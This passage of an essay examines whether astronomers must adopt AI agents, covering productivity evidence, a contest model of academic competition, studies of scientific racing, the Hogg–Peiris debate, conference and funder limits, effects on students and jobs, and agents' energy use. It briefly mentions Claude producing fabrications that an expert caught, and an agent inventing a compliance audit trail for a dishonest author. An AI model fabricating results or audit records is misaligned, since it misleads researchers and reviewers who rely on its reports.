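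Leading theorists now use AI tools in their ordinary work. Ed Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. His colleague Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that AI helps with calculations that used to be too long. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had contributed one of the wrong answers to Raju's test, sends one of his old papers a day to Astra, which finds something to correct in almost every one. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free, but that doesn't affect whether the errors are real. Finding a mistake in a published paper, or finishing a calculation that nobody would otherwise have attempted, adds to what physicists know.

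Larger discoveries have come more slowly. According to *虎嗅网*, OpenAI's AI proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the theory behind the nuclear forces, and Claude solved an open problem about black holes. Critics said OpenAI had exaggerated the importance of its result, and the same article says AI has not yet led a major discovery in physics. Raju's paper discusses why agents that calculate so well have not produced breakthroughs. One explanation is that deciding what to calculate is usually harder for physicists than doing the calculation. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, writes that the models drift during long projects, forget what they have established and struggle to choose the next useful step.

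### The evidence in February 2026 and now

When Kipping released his episode, the strongest evidence for an advantage was in papers and careers. The two large publication studies had just appeared, and both linked AI to higher output, although selection inflated the figures by an unknown amount and neither covered agents. Hardly anyone had measured what the lead professor was doing, because few scientists worked that way. In the month of the meeting, OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reported that roughly 1.3 million people used ChatGPT each week for advanced science and mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), most scientists and engineers used it for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation.

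His claim about the size of the gain therefore rested on his own experience and a few cases like Schwartz's. It was a reasonable guess about where the tools were going, but a poor description of what they did for most scientists that winter. Publishing more papers also helps scientists largely by putting them ahead of others. So the evidence in February supported the first premise of the necessity argument better than that of the benefit argument, even though the lead professor's reported replies relied on the benefit argument.

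The first premise of the benefit argument is now much stronger. For a calculation with a definite answer, AI can give a physicist in one attempt, for the price of a coffee, a result that would take an expert a day. That is a large absolute gain. Estimates for a scientist's whole week of work still range from about a sixth faster to twice as fast, and they are still self-reported. An astrophysicist who spends most of her time on code and calculation has good reason to expect more than that, provided she already knows which calculation she needs.

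## Whether adoption is unavoidable

"Unavoidable" can mean that AI will spread through astronomy, that a single researcher cannot stay competitive without it, or that the field cannot agree to limit it. Any of these can be true without the others. Email spread through universities, but a tenured professor who ignored it would have kept her job. A cyclist in a sport full of doping may have no chance of winning without drugs, yet the authorities can still test riders and ban those who fail. A field can fail to agree on a limit because nobody has the authority to set one, even when few of its members want the tool.

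Astronomers tend to combine these meanings. David Hogg told Sokol that "a lot of people think that it's too late to intervene", which is a claim about the field. An anonymous graduate student at the Center for Astrophysics said that students were trying to be realistic, because "this is what our careers are going to be". The student seems to have meant both that AI would spread and that nobody starting a career could refuse it.

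The prediction that AI use will spread is easy to accept. About a third of the people in the room at Princeton said in January that they had given AI agents access to their digital lives, and by the autumn some of the best-known theorists in physics were using AI in their everyday work. But "spread" covers everything from proofreading to full delegation, so the prediction can come true even if most astronomers don't work the way the lead professor does.

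The necessity argument depends on the claim about the single researcher, which a simple model can make more precise.

### A contest for one post

Suppose ten applicants compete for one post, which is worth 100 to whoever gets it, and each applicant's chance equals their share of the group's total output. If each produces one unit of work, each has a one-in-ten chance, worth 10. AI doubles the output of anyone who uses it. If one applicant adopts it alone, she produces 2 of the 11 units, and her chance is worth 18.2. If everyone else adopts it and she doesn't, she produces 1 of 19 units, and her chance is worth 5.3. If all ten adopt it, each produces 2 of 20 units, and each applicant's chance is worth 10 again.

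When *k* of her nine rivals use AI, she can expect 100/(10 + *k*) without it and 200/(11 + *k*) with it.

| Rivals using AI | Her prospects if she abstains | Her prospects if she adopts | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

The gain shrinks as more rivals adopt but never falls below about 4.7. If the drawbacks of using AI, counting money, time, privacy and any skills she loses, add up to less than that, she does better by adopting whatever the others do. The same is true of the other nine. If the drawbacks total 3 for each person, all ten adopt, and each ends up with 7 instead of the 10 they had before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes their own best choice and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back.

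An applicant who considers only her own prospects still adopts, even if doing so harms people outside the contest. If each of the ten applicants causes harm valued at 20, together they cause 200 while competing for a post worth 100. An applicant who cared about the harm could refuse to adopt, but she would prevent only a tenth of it and nearly halve her chance of getting the job.

Adoption can also stall partway. At a private cost of 6, five applicants adopt and the other five don't, because a sixth adopter would gain only 5.8. The five who use AI get 7.3 each and the five who don't get 6.7, so all ten are worse off than before. If the private cost is above 8.2, nobody adopts.

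How much an abstainer loses depends heavily on how productive AI makes everyone else. If it raised output by a sixth, roughly what the survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests for a scientist's week, a lone abstainer's prospects would fall from 10 to 8.7. Plenty of people would accept that loss for a principle, or just to keep doing the part of the job they enjoy. If AI raised output tenfold, the most optimistic reading of the lead professor's 90% estimate, her prospects would fall to 1.1. Most of the evidence so far puts the gain closer to a sixth than to tenfold.

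### When universal adoption is a real gain

The contest leaves out the value of the science. Applicants who double their output produce extra results, which may be worth something to other astronomers, the public and themselves. Call the value of one applicant's extra science *v*, the loss she bears from using AI *c*, and the loss others bear *e*. Someone gets the post whether or not the applicants use AI, so the post drops out of the comparison, and universal adoption is a net gain if *v* is greater than *c* + *e*. If *c* is 3 and *e* is 2, extra science worth 4 leaves the world 1 worse off for each adopter, while extra science worth 8 leaves it 3 better off.

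Adopting AI gives an applicant a better chance of the post, which is a positional advantage, and extra science, which is an absolute one. An applicant who values her own extra results at more than 3 would adopt AI even without rivals, so she isn't trapped. If nearly all the value of the extra science goes to other people, the race leaves the applicants worse off but pushes them into work that benefits everyone else. A limit on AI would then do harm, even if every applicant wanted one.

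Alyssa Goodman's map of a galaxy's spiral arms has a high *v* if it is correct. The paper in which Claude restated existing ideas for Cecilia Garraffo has a negative *v* because it only took up her time. Extra papers also become less valuable as their number grows, because astronomers have limited time to read and referee them. Trotta mentions a 2026 AI conference that was testing AI-assisted peer review to handle a record 31,000 submissions. That many submissions give referees their own reason to use AI, which the ten-applicant model doesn't include.

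### Jobs, grants, telescope time and credit

The model assumes a fixed prize that goes to whoever produces the most. Academic jobs fit this assumption fairly well. Hogg writes that scholars with more papers and citations tend to do better in job searches, especially early in their careers, because early work is hard to judge in any other way. He dislikes this but expects it to put heavy pressure on scientists to use tools that speed up analysis and writing. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), an analysis of how career incentives affect research, likewise finds that people often treat volume alone as a measure of quality. It quotes the physicist Peter Higgs, who doubted in 2013 that he could still get an academic job: "I don't think I would be regarded as productive enough."

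Hiring committees also read letters and listen to talks, so doubling the number of papers won't double anyone's chances. If the number of papers decided only half of the outcome, and AI didn't affect the other half, the lone abstainer would expect 7.6 instead of 5.3. Adopting would then be worth it only if the private cost were below about 2.4.

Grants and telescope time are fixed too, at least in any one year, because a funding agency has a set budget and an observatory has a limited number of clear nights. If agents help every astronomer write a more persuasive proposal, the telescope still has the same number of hours. Agents bring some absolute advantage if they also improve the proposed research, because the hours then go to better observations.

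Publication is different because astronomy journals can print one good paper without turning away another. In the interview study *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), a faculty member explains that competing teams "can all publish" because their datasets and calibration methods differ. Agreement between the teams makes the result more robust.

Economists compete for limited space in the top journals. According to *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the market for junior research jobs, submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the journals published fewer articles. Acceptance rates fell from about 15% to 6%. The average published paper became nearly three times as long, as journals asked for more checks and revisions. Some of those checks presumably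 made the papers more reliable, but the extra work did not create more places in the journals.

Scientists also compete to publish discoveries first. If the first team received all the credit, a group slightly slower than its AI-using rivals might get none. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how credit is divided between competing teams in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these researchers to deposit each structure in a shared database, which hides it from competitors until about the time of publication. This allowed the two economists to find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other.

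Coming second did much less harm than scientists think. The losing team's project was only 2.6% less likely to reach publication, and its paper got 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the pair's total. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed that the citation penalty would be 59%. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the estimate from the database was 3%. If astronomers are as pessimistic, the claim that those who don't adopt agentic AI will fall behind seems more alarming to them than it should.

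The fear is more realistic for some scientists. Novices who lost a race got 34% fewer citations to their later work, and veterans got 16% fewer. A well-known lab that lost to an obscure one still took 54% of the two labs' combined citations, while an obscure lab that lost to a well-known one took 35%. These races took place between 1999 and 2017, over questions with one right answer, so the exact percentages may not apply to astronomy.

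### What racing does to quality

The model treats every unit of output as equally good. In a companion article, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competition makes the work worse. They start from the premise that more time improves a project but raises the risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects attract the most competitors, so these should be the most rushed.

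Testing this requires a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how the project turned out. Hill and Stein used what researchers knew before they started, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations each protein structure would earn. They measured quality with technical scores that researchers can't easily inflate, including the resolution of the experimental data. Structures near the top of the range of predicted importance were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

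Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are of lower quality because the proteins are harder to work out or because scientists compete to publish them first. They looked at structural genomics groups, which receive federal funding to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the result, the drop in quality for important proteins should have been just as large in these groups. It was smaller, which suggests that competition caused much of the drop elsewhere.

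A survey experiment in several other fields, including condensed-matter physics and optics, received 8,237 responses. Researchers who were told to imagine more competition expected to finish sooner in every field, and in ten of eleven estimates they planned fewer quality checks. In the original survey, an index of planned checks fell by a modest 3.4%. Astronomy was not among the fields, but the pattern is consistent enough that astronomers would probably respond similarly.

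None of this measures the effect of AI. AI speeds up writing and coding more than it speeds up checking, and checking was the most common complaint among the scientists in OpenAI's survey. If AI sped up every stage of research equally, all the teams could finish sooner with the same care. Instead, checking is the one slow stage left, and a team in a hurry could cut it short without readers noticing.

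The harm done by rushed work depends on how easily someone can repair it. Suppose a biologist could get a good structure in a year but publishes a rough one after six months. Another team that wants the good version usually has to start again with new crystals, so the two teams spend eighteen months on what one could have done in twelve. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeat work recovers most of the lost quality, at a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

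Agents' mistakes would usually do less harm in astronomy. Most of what agents do for astronomers is analysis, and a faulty analysis of archived data is easy to redo. A badly planned observation does more damage because it wastes telescope time. But someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. Hogg points out that a wrong result in biology fails when a drug company tries to use it, whereas nobody uses astronomical results for anything that would expose an error. Wrong results in astronomy can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and mislead researchers who build on them.

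### David Hogg's case against both extremes

Hogg's paper "Why do we do astrophysics?" grew out of a talk at New York University in September 2025. According to Sokol, an AI system called Denario produced whole research papers on the screen behind the speaker while he talked. He told the audience, mostly graduate students, that nobody needed graduate students any more. One of the students, Matthew Daunt, told Hogg "I'm not cattle" when they met afterward.

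Hogg begins his answer with a list of "points of agreement" about astrophysics, including that it produces new knowledge, depends on trust, and should treat people as ends and never merely as means. By the last of these, a professor should give a student a project because the student will learn from it. Hogg then tests two extreme policies against the list.

Under "let-them-cook", astronomers would let AI conceive, carry out and write up most of the research. Hogg concedes that this would satisfy much of his list, since the machines would produce new knowledge quickly and without exploiting anyone. He objects that people learn astrophysics only by doing it, so if they hand the work over, they will stop becoming astrophysicists and eventually there will be none.

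Hogg doesn't think people and machines could simply share the work. An AI system can write a paper in minutes, while a human team needs months, a ratio of about 100,000. Astronomers in the United States could already run perhaps 10,000 copies at once, so he estimates that machines could produce as much as a billion times what an individual does. Astronomers have a duty to check and cite relevant work, and they could never keep up. Hogg admits that there may not be a billion good project ideas a year, which seriously weakens the calculation, but far fewer papers would still overwhelm a few thousand readers.

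The opposite policy, "ban-and-punish", would leave research much as it was in 2019. Hogg rejects it because enforcement would turn into an arms race between AI-generated text and detection software. He also thinks a ban would violate academic freedom, hold back early-career researchers and waste funders' money when they could get the same measurement more cheaply.

Hogg believes there must be a middle way but isn't sure he can find it, and he doesn't see how astronomers could agree on one or enforce it. He passes on two suggestions from colleagues. Adrian Price-Whelan proposed treating an LLM like a colleague who isn't a coauthor, whom one might ask to speed up some code but not to write the introduction. Joseph Long suggested that nobody should ask readers to engage with something that took far less time to write than to read. The only rule Hogg firmly supports is disclosure.

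Part of the paper is already out of date. In February, Hogg wrote that LLMs produced only "slop" and weren't trustworthy, but by the autumn they were finding errors in experts' published work. His main objection doesn't depend on the models being bad and, if anything, gets stronger as they improve, because astronomers will be tempted to hand over more of their work.

### The replies

Hogg's most disputed point is that astrophysicists don't do research to learn the answers. He argues that anyone who can earn a doctorate in astrophysics could make much more money elsewhere and use it to pay several astronomers, who would find the answers sooner. People who choose to do the work themselves must therefore want the work. But being good at physics doesn't make someone good at finance, and few astronomers could have matched Jim Simons, the hedge-fund founder whose foundation pays for the Flatiron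 Institute. Astrophysicists who want to do the work themselves can also care about the answers, just as a mountaineer who refuses a helicopter can still care about reaching the summit.

Garraffo does want the answers. When Sokol asked her about a future with fewer human discoveries, she said that hiding the truth so that people could feel they had discovered it would be "very narcissistic, in a way". She was answering a reporter, not Hogg, but if she means it, his point isn't true of everyone in the field. She would like AI's progress to halt, but astronomers can't make that happen because they don't build the models. They could only limit how they use them, which raises Hogg's problem of getting a whole field to agree.

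*Large language models are not the problem* (Peiris, 2026), published in *Nature Astronomy*, is the fullest reply. Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, uses Claude to test her arguments before she takes them to colleagues, and members of her team write code with AI. Hogg had complained that an LLM never gives the same answer twice. Peiris replies that this matters only if the answer is the final product. Once her team has tested the code and stored a fixed version, anyone can run it again and get the same result. She shares Hogg's worry about systems that run whole projects with little oversight, but thinks people wrongly extend it to these more limited uses.

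She argues more broadly that astronomers are blaming AI for a fault in how they reward one another. Universities and funders counted papers long before ChatGPT, and professors with large grants took on more students than they could train because more students meant more papers. She also argues that if an LLM can replicate someone's contribution, the work had little substance to begin with. That argument was easier to defend in the spring, before models solved research-level problems in theoretical physics that nobody would call insubstantial.

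Hogg and Peiris also disagree about whether ideas are scarce. Hogg says every astrophysicist has more project ideas than time. Peiris thinks the hardest part of science is working out which problems matter and "learning which papers not to write". Both could be right if astronomers have many ideas but few good ones. Most of the extra papers that AI makes possible would then add little, the value *v* in the contest would be small, and universal adoption would be closer to a trap.

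Hogg wrote in his blog post *The LLMs, and why do we do astrophysics?* (2026) that the first day's responses were supportive and that even the objections were constructive. In a comment on the post, Mario Pasquato said he disagreed "pretty hard" with Hogg's assumptions and had written a critical essay. Hogg had expected such disagreement, and says in the paper that some astrophysicists will reject each of his points of agreement. Any rule for the whole field would therefore have to be acceptable to people who don't share his reasons for it.

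### Limits that scientists have agreed on

Scientists have agreed to limits before. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year and could withhold money from institutions that broke them.

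Asilomar is the best precedent for limiting the use of a technique itself, but the biologists there had advantages that astronomers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and inspectors could check their equipment. The biologists would also have been among the first infected if something escaped. An astronomer can use AI on a laptop at home, and the harms fall mostly on other people.

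In 2025, after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, the NIH limited each investigator to six a year. It also said that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. The cap is much easier to enforce than the AI rule, because the agency can count names in a database but has to work out whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

Astronomers have changed their own rules too. In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the Hubble telescope's science program, began dual-anonymous review, which hides proposers' names from reviewers. The institute could enforce this because anyone who wants time on Hubble has to apply through it, and it can disqualify proposals that reveal who wrote them. The policy reduces the advantage of a famous name, which shows that an institution that controls a resource can change what helps applicants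 win it. It does not limit the use of AI or the number of proposals.

Computer scientists have moved fastest on AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI, but its 2027 edition limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, set its 2027 limit at 20 papers for most authors and one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. Both conferences can enforce their limits by counting papers, and an author who ignores the limits loses the chance to present.

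These caps limit the reward for volume only for the most prolific authors. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 of previous editions. A limit of five does not stop a thousand extra people from submitting one paper each. ICLR's rule for newcomers targets this kind of growth, but it penalizes talented outsiders as much as careless ones. Ethan Vishniac, who edits the American Astronomical Society's journals, expects something similar in astronomy. He told Sokol that low-quality work could "strangle the system" and that the only solution was "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping".

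A limit on what hiring committees read would affect competition for jobs more directly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in November 2026 that a group of theory faculty had urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. If each applicant would write three papers without AI and six with it, a committee that reads only three would see the same number from everyone. An applicant who uses AI could still choose the best three of six, or spend the time she saves on improving them, so AI would keep some of its advantage. That advantage would come from the quality of the papers, which is more likely than their number to benefit other people.

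The proposal would be harder to enforce than a conference limit, because each university hires on its own. A department that secretly counted all of a candidate's papers would face no penalty. But the proposal would need no detector and no agreement from the candidates, and a single department could adopt it immediately.

Other conferences regulate the use of AI itself. AISTATS, an AI and statistics conference, lets authors use AI if they disclose how, and requires a statement even from those who didn't use it. It forbids reviewers to generate reviews with an LLM and may reject their own papers if they do. For its 2026 track of position papers, NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, ran submissions through AI-detection software and asked authors whose papers showed significant AI involvement for an audit trail proving that they had followed the rules. Honest authors may find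 this a nuisance, and a dishonest one could have an agent invent the trail, which is the kind of arms race Hogg predicted.

Testing what the author understands is more promising. STOC's videos do this to some extent, and so would the questions to job candidates. Peiris proposes a similar norm for astronomy, that authors should be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers, whatever tools they used. An astronomer who had an agent write her code could pass easily. Someone who had delegated the whole project might not, and an examiner could find this out in an hour without having to detect how the paper was written. The test therefore limits full delegation while still allowing astronomers to use AI.

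So the claim that a field can't agree to limit AI is too strong. It seems roughly right about private use, which nobody can see, but wrong about the reward for volume, which conferences and agencies changed within a year or two of noticing a problem. That reward is also why researchers who abstain from AI are at a disadvantage. Astronomy has only a few thousand researchers and a small number of major telescopes, funders and journals, so it should find such changes easier than most fields. But astronomers also compete with other physicists for university posts and public money, so rules that slow work within astronomy could help an astronomer there and still hurt them in the wider competition.

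### Whether a field without urgency has less reason to race

Rafael Martínez-Galarza told Sokol that he didn't see why anyone would rush to understand the universe "if that means a step back in the human experience".

Most astronomical results can wait, but some can't. Hogg says the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth is the only branch of the field with a substantial practical use, and he notes that no supernova ever repeats. An astronomer who doesn't point a telescope at one in time loses the data for good. In such cases it makes sense to let software decide quickly what to observe, but the interpretation can usually wait.

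In the contest, low urgency reduces *v*, because part of the value of extra output comes from having results sooner. It does not change the 4.7 that each applicant gains by adopting, because the post will be filled this year however urgent the research is. A postdoctoral researcher with two years left on her contract is under the same pressure whether she studies galaxies or cancer.

A collective limit would do less harm in a field where the work is less urgent. If cancer researchers agreed to work more slowly, patients might die who would otherwise have lived, and anyone proposing the agreement would have to justify that risk. If astronomers agreed to publish less, they would mainly delay findings that they and the public would enjoy. Funders might still object because, in Hogg's view, astronomers owe them efficient use of what is essentially a gift.

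Funders can also pay for work that scientists don't have to race to finish. Ryan Hill gave an example in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025). From 2000 to 2015, the US government paid laboratories to work through lists of proteins without encouraging them to write many papers. Hill thinks the arrival of AI is a good time to reconsider what science rewards. An observatory or a foundation could offer astronomers similar terms, with contracts long enough that they don't have to worry about how many papers they publish each year.

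## Job displacement, climate impact and privacy

The contest for one post used an invented figure for the harm that AI use does to outsiders. For climate impact, a rough measurement can now replace it. The evidence on jobs is patchier, and nobody seems to have measured the loss of privacy. These harms affect different people, and one researcher who limited their AI use would prevent far more of some harms than of others.

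### What a doctoral student costs

People at Princeton who raised job losses may have been thinking of the whole economy. Within astronomy, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers are the most exposed, because they do much of the coding and data analysis that agents now do well. In *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, Kipping puts the cost of a doctoral student at $100,000 a year, including salary, health insurance and tuition. That is more than 400 times the price of a $20-a-month AI subscription.

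That ratio overstates how much cheaper the software is. The lead professor was spending hundreds of dollars a month on it, and at $300 a month the student costs only 28 times as much. An agent also needs a supervisor, as Schwartz found when he spent more than 50 hours on one paper. And tuition is partly a transfer from a research grant to the university, which would have to pay for most of the same professors and buildings without the student.

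A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes the money pays for the student's results. Karamanis (2026), in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, describes how a new astrophysics professor typically starts a doctoral student on a project that would take her a month or two, expecting the student to need about a year. If she earns $200,000 a year, two months of her time cost about $33,000, a third of what the student's year costs. Judged on price per result, professors should have stopped taking first-year students long before ChatGPT, but they kept taking them because the students become scientists.

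A model doesn't develop in that way by doing a project. *Thoughts on AI in academia*, an academic's blog post, points out that people write papers both to report an advance and to learn how to make the next one, and that LLMs are good at the reporting and very bad at the learning. AI companies release better models every few months, so a professor may well have a better assistant for her second project than for her first. But that improvement belongs to the company, which could raise the model's price or withdraw it.

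Kipping only imagined someone using the comparison to argue against training students, but the guest speaker at New York University in September 2025 came close to making that argument to students. According to Sokol, he asked why anyone would wait months for a young scientist to do a project when an AI could give the answer within an hour. Matthew Daunt, then in the later years of his doctorate, said the remark "kind of pissed me off". The papers that Denario produced behind the speaker were weak evidence for his claim. Some were plausible, but others were obviously goofy, and Daunt thought that even the most impressive ones didn't look very useful.

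Even milder comparisons can sound threatening to students. Schwartz's "AI grad student" post put Claude at about the level of a second-year student. The anonymous student at the Center for Astrophysics told Sokol that the post implied everyone in the office was obsolete until their third year, but doubted that students were so easy to replace.

Some displacement is less visible than the loss of a doctoral place. The essayist on DEV Community expects small collaborations to disappear, because researchers often invite a coauthor to do one calculation or write code using an unfamiliar library, and an agent can now do either in minutes. Kipping already publishes papers alone, which is unusual in his field. A postdoctoral researcher who would once have done that calculation unknowingly misses out on a publication and a working relationship with a senior colleague.

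### Routine work as training

Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known argument that handing routine work to AI harms students. He imagines two students, Alice and Bob, with similar projects. Alice reads the papers herself, gets stuck, writes plotting scripts that produce garbage and slowly works out why. Bob has an agent summarize the papers, debug his code and write up the result. After a year each has published one sound but unremarkable paper, and their supervisor sees no difference between them. But Alice can now follow a new paper or see that a plot is wrong, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent.

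Karamanis thinks nobody can remove the tedious part of the work and keep the educational part, because a student only learns years later which afternoon of debugging taught her something. He uses agents himself, as do most people in his research group, and he sees no harm in asking one for a forgotten plotting command. But he considers it important that his colleagues learned to do the work before they delegated it. He credits Schwartz's decades of calculating by hand with catching Claude's fabrications, which Bob would have published.

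History offers some support to both sides. Astronomers have handed over routine work many times. Sokol describes an early program that employed hairdressers, who had lost their customers in the French Revolution, to calculate logarithms. Machines later took over that work without causing a shortage of astronomers. But tedious work has sometimes produced useful results. In the 1930s Muriel Mussells Seyfert, one of the women Harvard employed as "computers", marked 431 galaxies by hand within a circle on a single glass plate. Her count helped support an early suggestion that the Coma Cluster contained unseen matter.

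Alice and Bob are also invented, and Karamanis makes Bob an extreme case. A real student might ask an agent to explain its fix and learn as much as they would from being stuck for an hour. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) provide the best real evidence in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* They ran detection software on the abstracts of about 226,000 STEM dissertations from American universities. The software found AI writing in none of the abstracts from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026. Graduates whose dissertations contained it were less likely to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry, than others from the same program and year.

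This fits Karamanis's argument, but other explanations fit too. A student who has already accepted a job at a software company has little reason to polish a dissertation, so the career choice may have come before the AI writing. Language probably doesn't explain the link with careers, because Gross and colleagues found that it was strongest among students from the United States. Students from non-English-speaking countries did use AI more, though, and some of them may have done all the thinking and had help only with the English. Nobody has yet taken the agents away from both kinds of student to test what they can do.

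Karamanis tells people who advise waiting for better models that stronger models will widen the range of problems an expert can supervise, but someone must still know what a right answer looks like. That argument was more convincing in March than it is now. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra was correcting the experts' own solutions in Raju's test, so a model can do part of the supervising when a calculation has a definite answer. As the need for trained people to catch errors shrinks, astronomers' case for training students in the same way will increasingly have to rest on wanting people who understand the universe and can decide what to ask about it.

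### Admissions, funding cuts and AI

American physics and astronomy programs have fewer places for new graduate students than they did two years ago. Mulvey and Owens (2026) report in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* that first-year enrollment in physics departments that grant doctorates fell by 8%, or 270 students, in the fall of 2025. Apart from the pandemic year of 2020, this was the largest drop since 1994. Of the 102 astronomy programs covered in the March 2026 *Report from the AAS Graduate Admissions Task Force* (Levesque, 2026), about half were admitting students as usual, 32% were taking fewer, 15% had not decided and 3% had canceled admissions.

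The evidence points to money and visas, rather than AI, as the causes of the fall in physics enrollment. Enrollment fell by 11% among international students and 5% among Americans. Visa problems affect only international students, whereas an agent that could replace a first-year student could replace one from either group. The chairs who answered the American Institute of Physics survey in spring 2026 complained about research budgets and visas, and AI is not among the main themes that Mulvey and Owens list. More than half of the departments had made fewer offers to international students for fall 2026, while about as many departments had increased offers to Americans as had reduced them.

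The timing also fits funding better than coding agents as the cause. In April 2025, before coding agents were in wide use among astronomers, department chairs expected to take 13% fewer doctoral students, according to Physics Today's *Funding uncertainties muddle graduate admissions*. They expected first-year enrollment to fall by 25% at private institutions and 7% at public ones. Uncertainty about funding is enough to have this effect, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. Departments promise students support for the five or six years a doctorate takes, often from grants that the government might now cancel before the student finishes.

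The astronomy department at the University of Washington gave this reason. Emily Levesque, who teaches there and chairs the astronomy admissions group, told the Seattle-area radio station KNKX (2025) that the department would admit nobody for 2026–27 because it couldn't predict how many grants it would have. She hadn't seen this happen in her ten years there. In Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025), the higher-education researcher Julie Posselt said the cuts accelerated a trend that was already under way. The article also mentions the unionization of graduate students as another strain on university budgets.

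Comparable 2026 figures for postdoctoral hiring in astronomy don't seem to exist. The available data come from neighboring fields and mostly concern expectations. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the funding changes of early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier, though AI had little to do with that drop. By November 2026, AI was the main worry in mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% of respondents to a survey by MIT doctoral students expected it to become harder to get an academic post.

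AI seems to be reducing demand for some junior work. *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*, a summary of a feature in *Nature*, says that many of the more than four dozen researchers interviewed saw less need for people who write code or do basic data analysis. Most doctoral students eventually leave academia, and astronomers have often moved into software. But *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a collapse in entry-level postings for computer science graduates in New York City. Postings also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so the decline doesn't show how many jobs were lost to AI.

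A department that loses students to a budget cut may learn to manage with AI agents, and then see less reason to restore the places when the money returns. No one has shown that this has happened yet. It would be fairly easy to detect, because admissions would stay low after funding and visas had recovered.

While she has the money, a single professor can reduce this harm by taking on a student for a project that an agent could have done. One more person then gets several years of training, which makes a large difference to that person. Her decision not to use an agent doesn't protect the jobs of programmers in New York, because those jobs don't depend on one astronomer's subscription.

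Students who lose out get little in return from the professor who gains. She could spend the hours that AI saves her on teaching, but the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed put most of their saved time back into research. Her extra papers may benefit other astronomers, but not the students who never got to become astronomers.

### The energy of a prompt and of an agent

A short answer from a chatbot uses very little electricity. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, adjusted 134 published estimates to cover the same parts of a data center and arrived at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, gives a median of 0.31 Wh and concludes that some high-profile public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. The 3 Wh figure that circulated in 2023 is probably about ten times too high for a simple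 question.

Applying the low figure to agents is a much larger mistake in the other direction. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs in the summer of 2026 and published the results in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that LLMs read and write. About 96% of these tokens came from the agent rereading its own working memory at each step, and only 0.4% were text that Hausfather saw. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt.

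Hausfather's estimate ranges from 70 to 330 kWh because Anthropic doesn't publish the energy its models use per token, so he had to borrow conversion factors from other analysts. The biggest unknown is how much energy a model uses to reread text. He assumed 10% of the energy of reading new text, which matches the ratio of Anthropic's prices, but prices may not track energy use closely.

Electricity use per session varies widely between people. Simon Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, applied a similar method to his own logs, and his median session used about 41 Wh. Hausfather's used about 600 Wh, because he often ran several agents at once on large sets of climate data. Bahi gives 321 Wh for a typical session and 2,150 Wh for a developer's full day. Bahi's agent values are based on Couch and Hausfather, so they don't independently confirm those results, and 321 is almost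 exactly halfway between 41 and 600. The best available estimate of an agent's electricity use therefore depends largely on how two people work.

### One astronomer's emissions

An astronomer who works with agents 220 days a year and uses 2.15 kWh a day, Bahi's figure, would use 473 kWh a year. The average American power plant mix emits the equivalent of 341 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, counting other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. By this rough calculation, her agents would cause about 161 kg of emissions a year.

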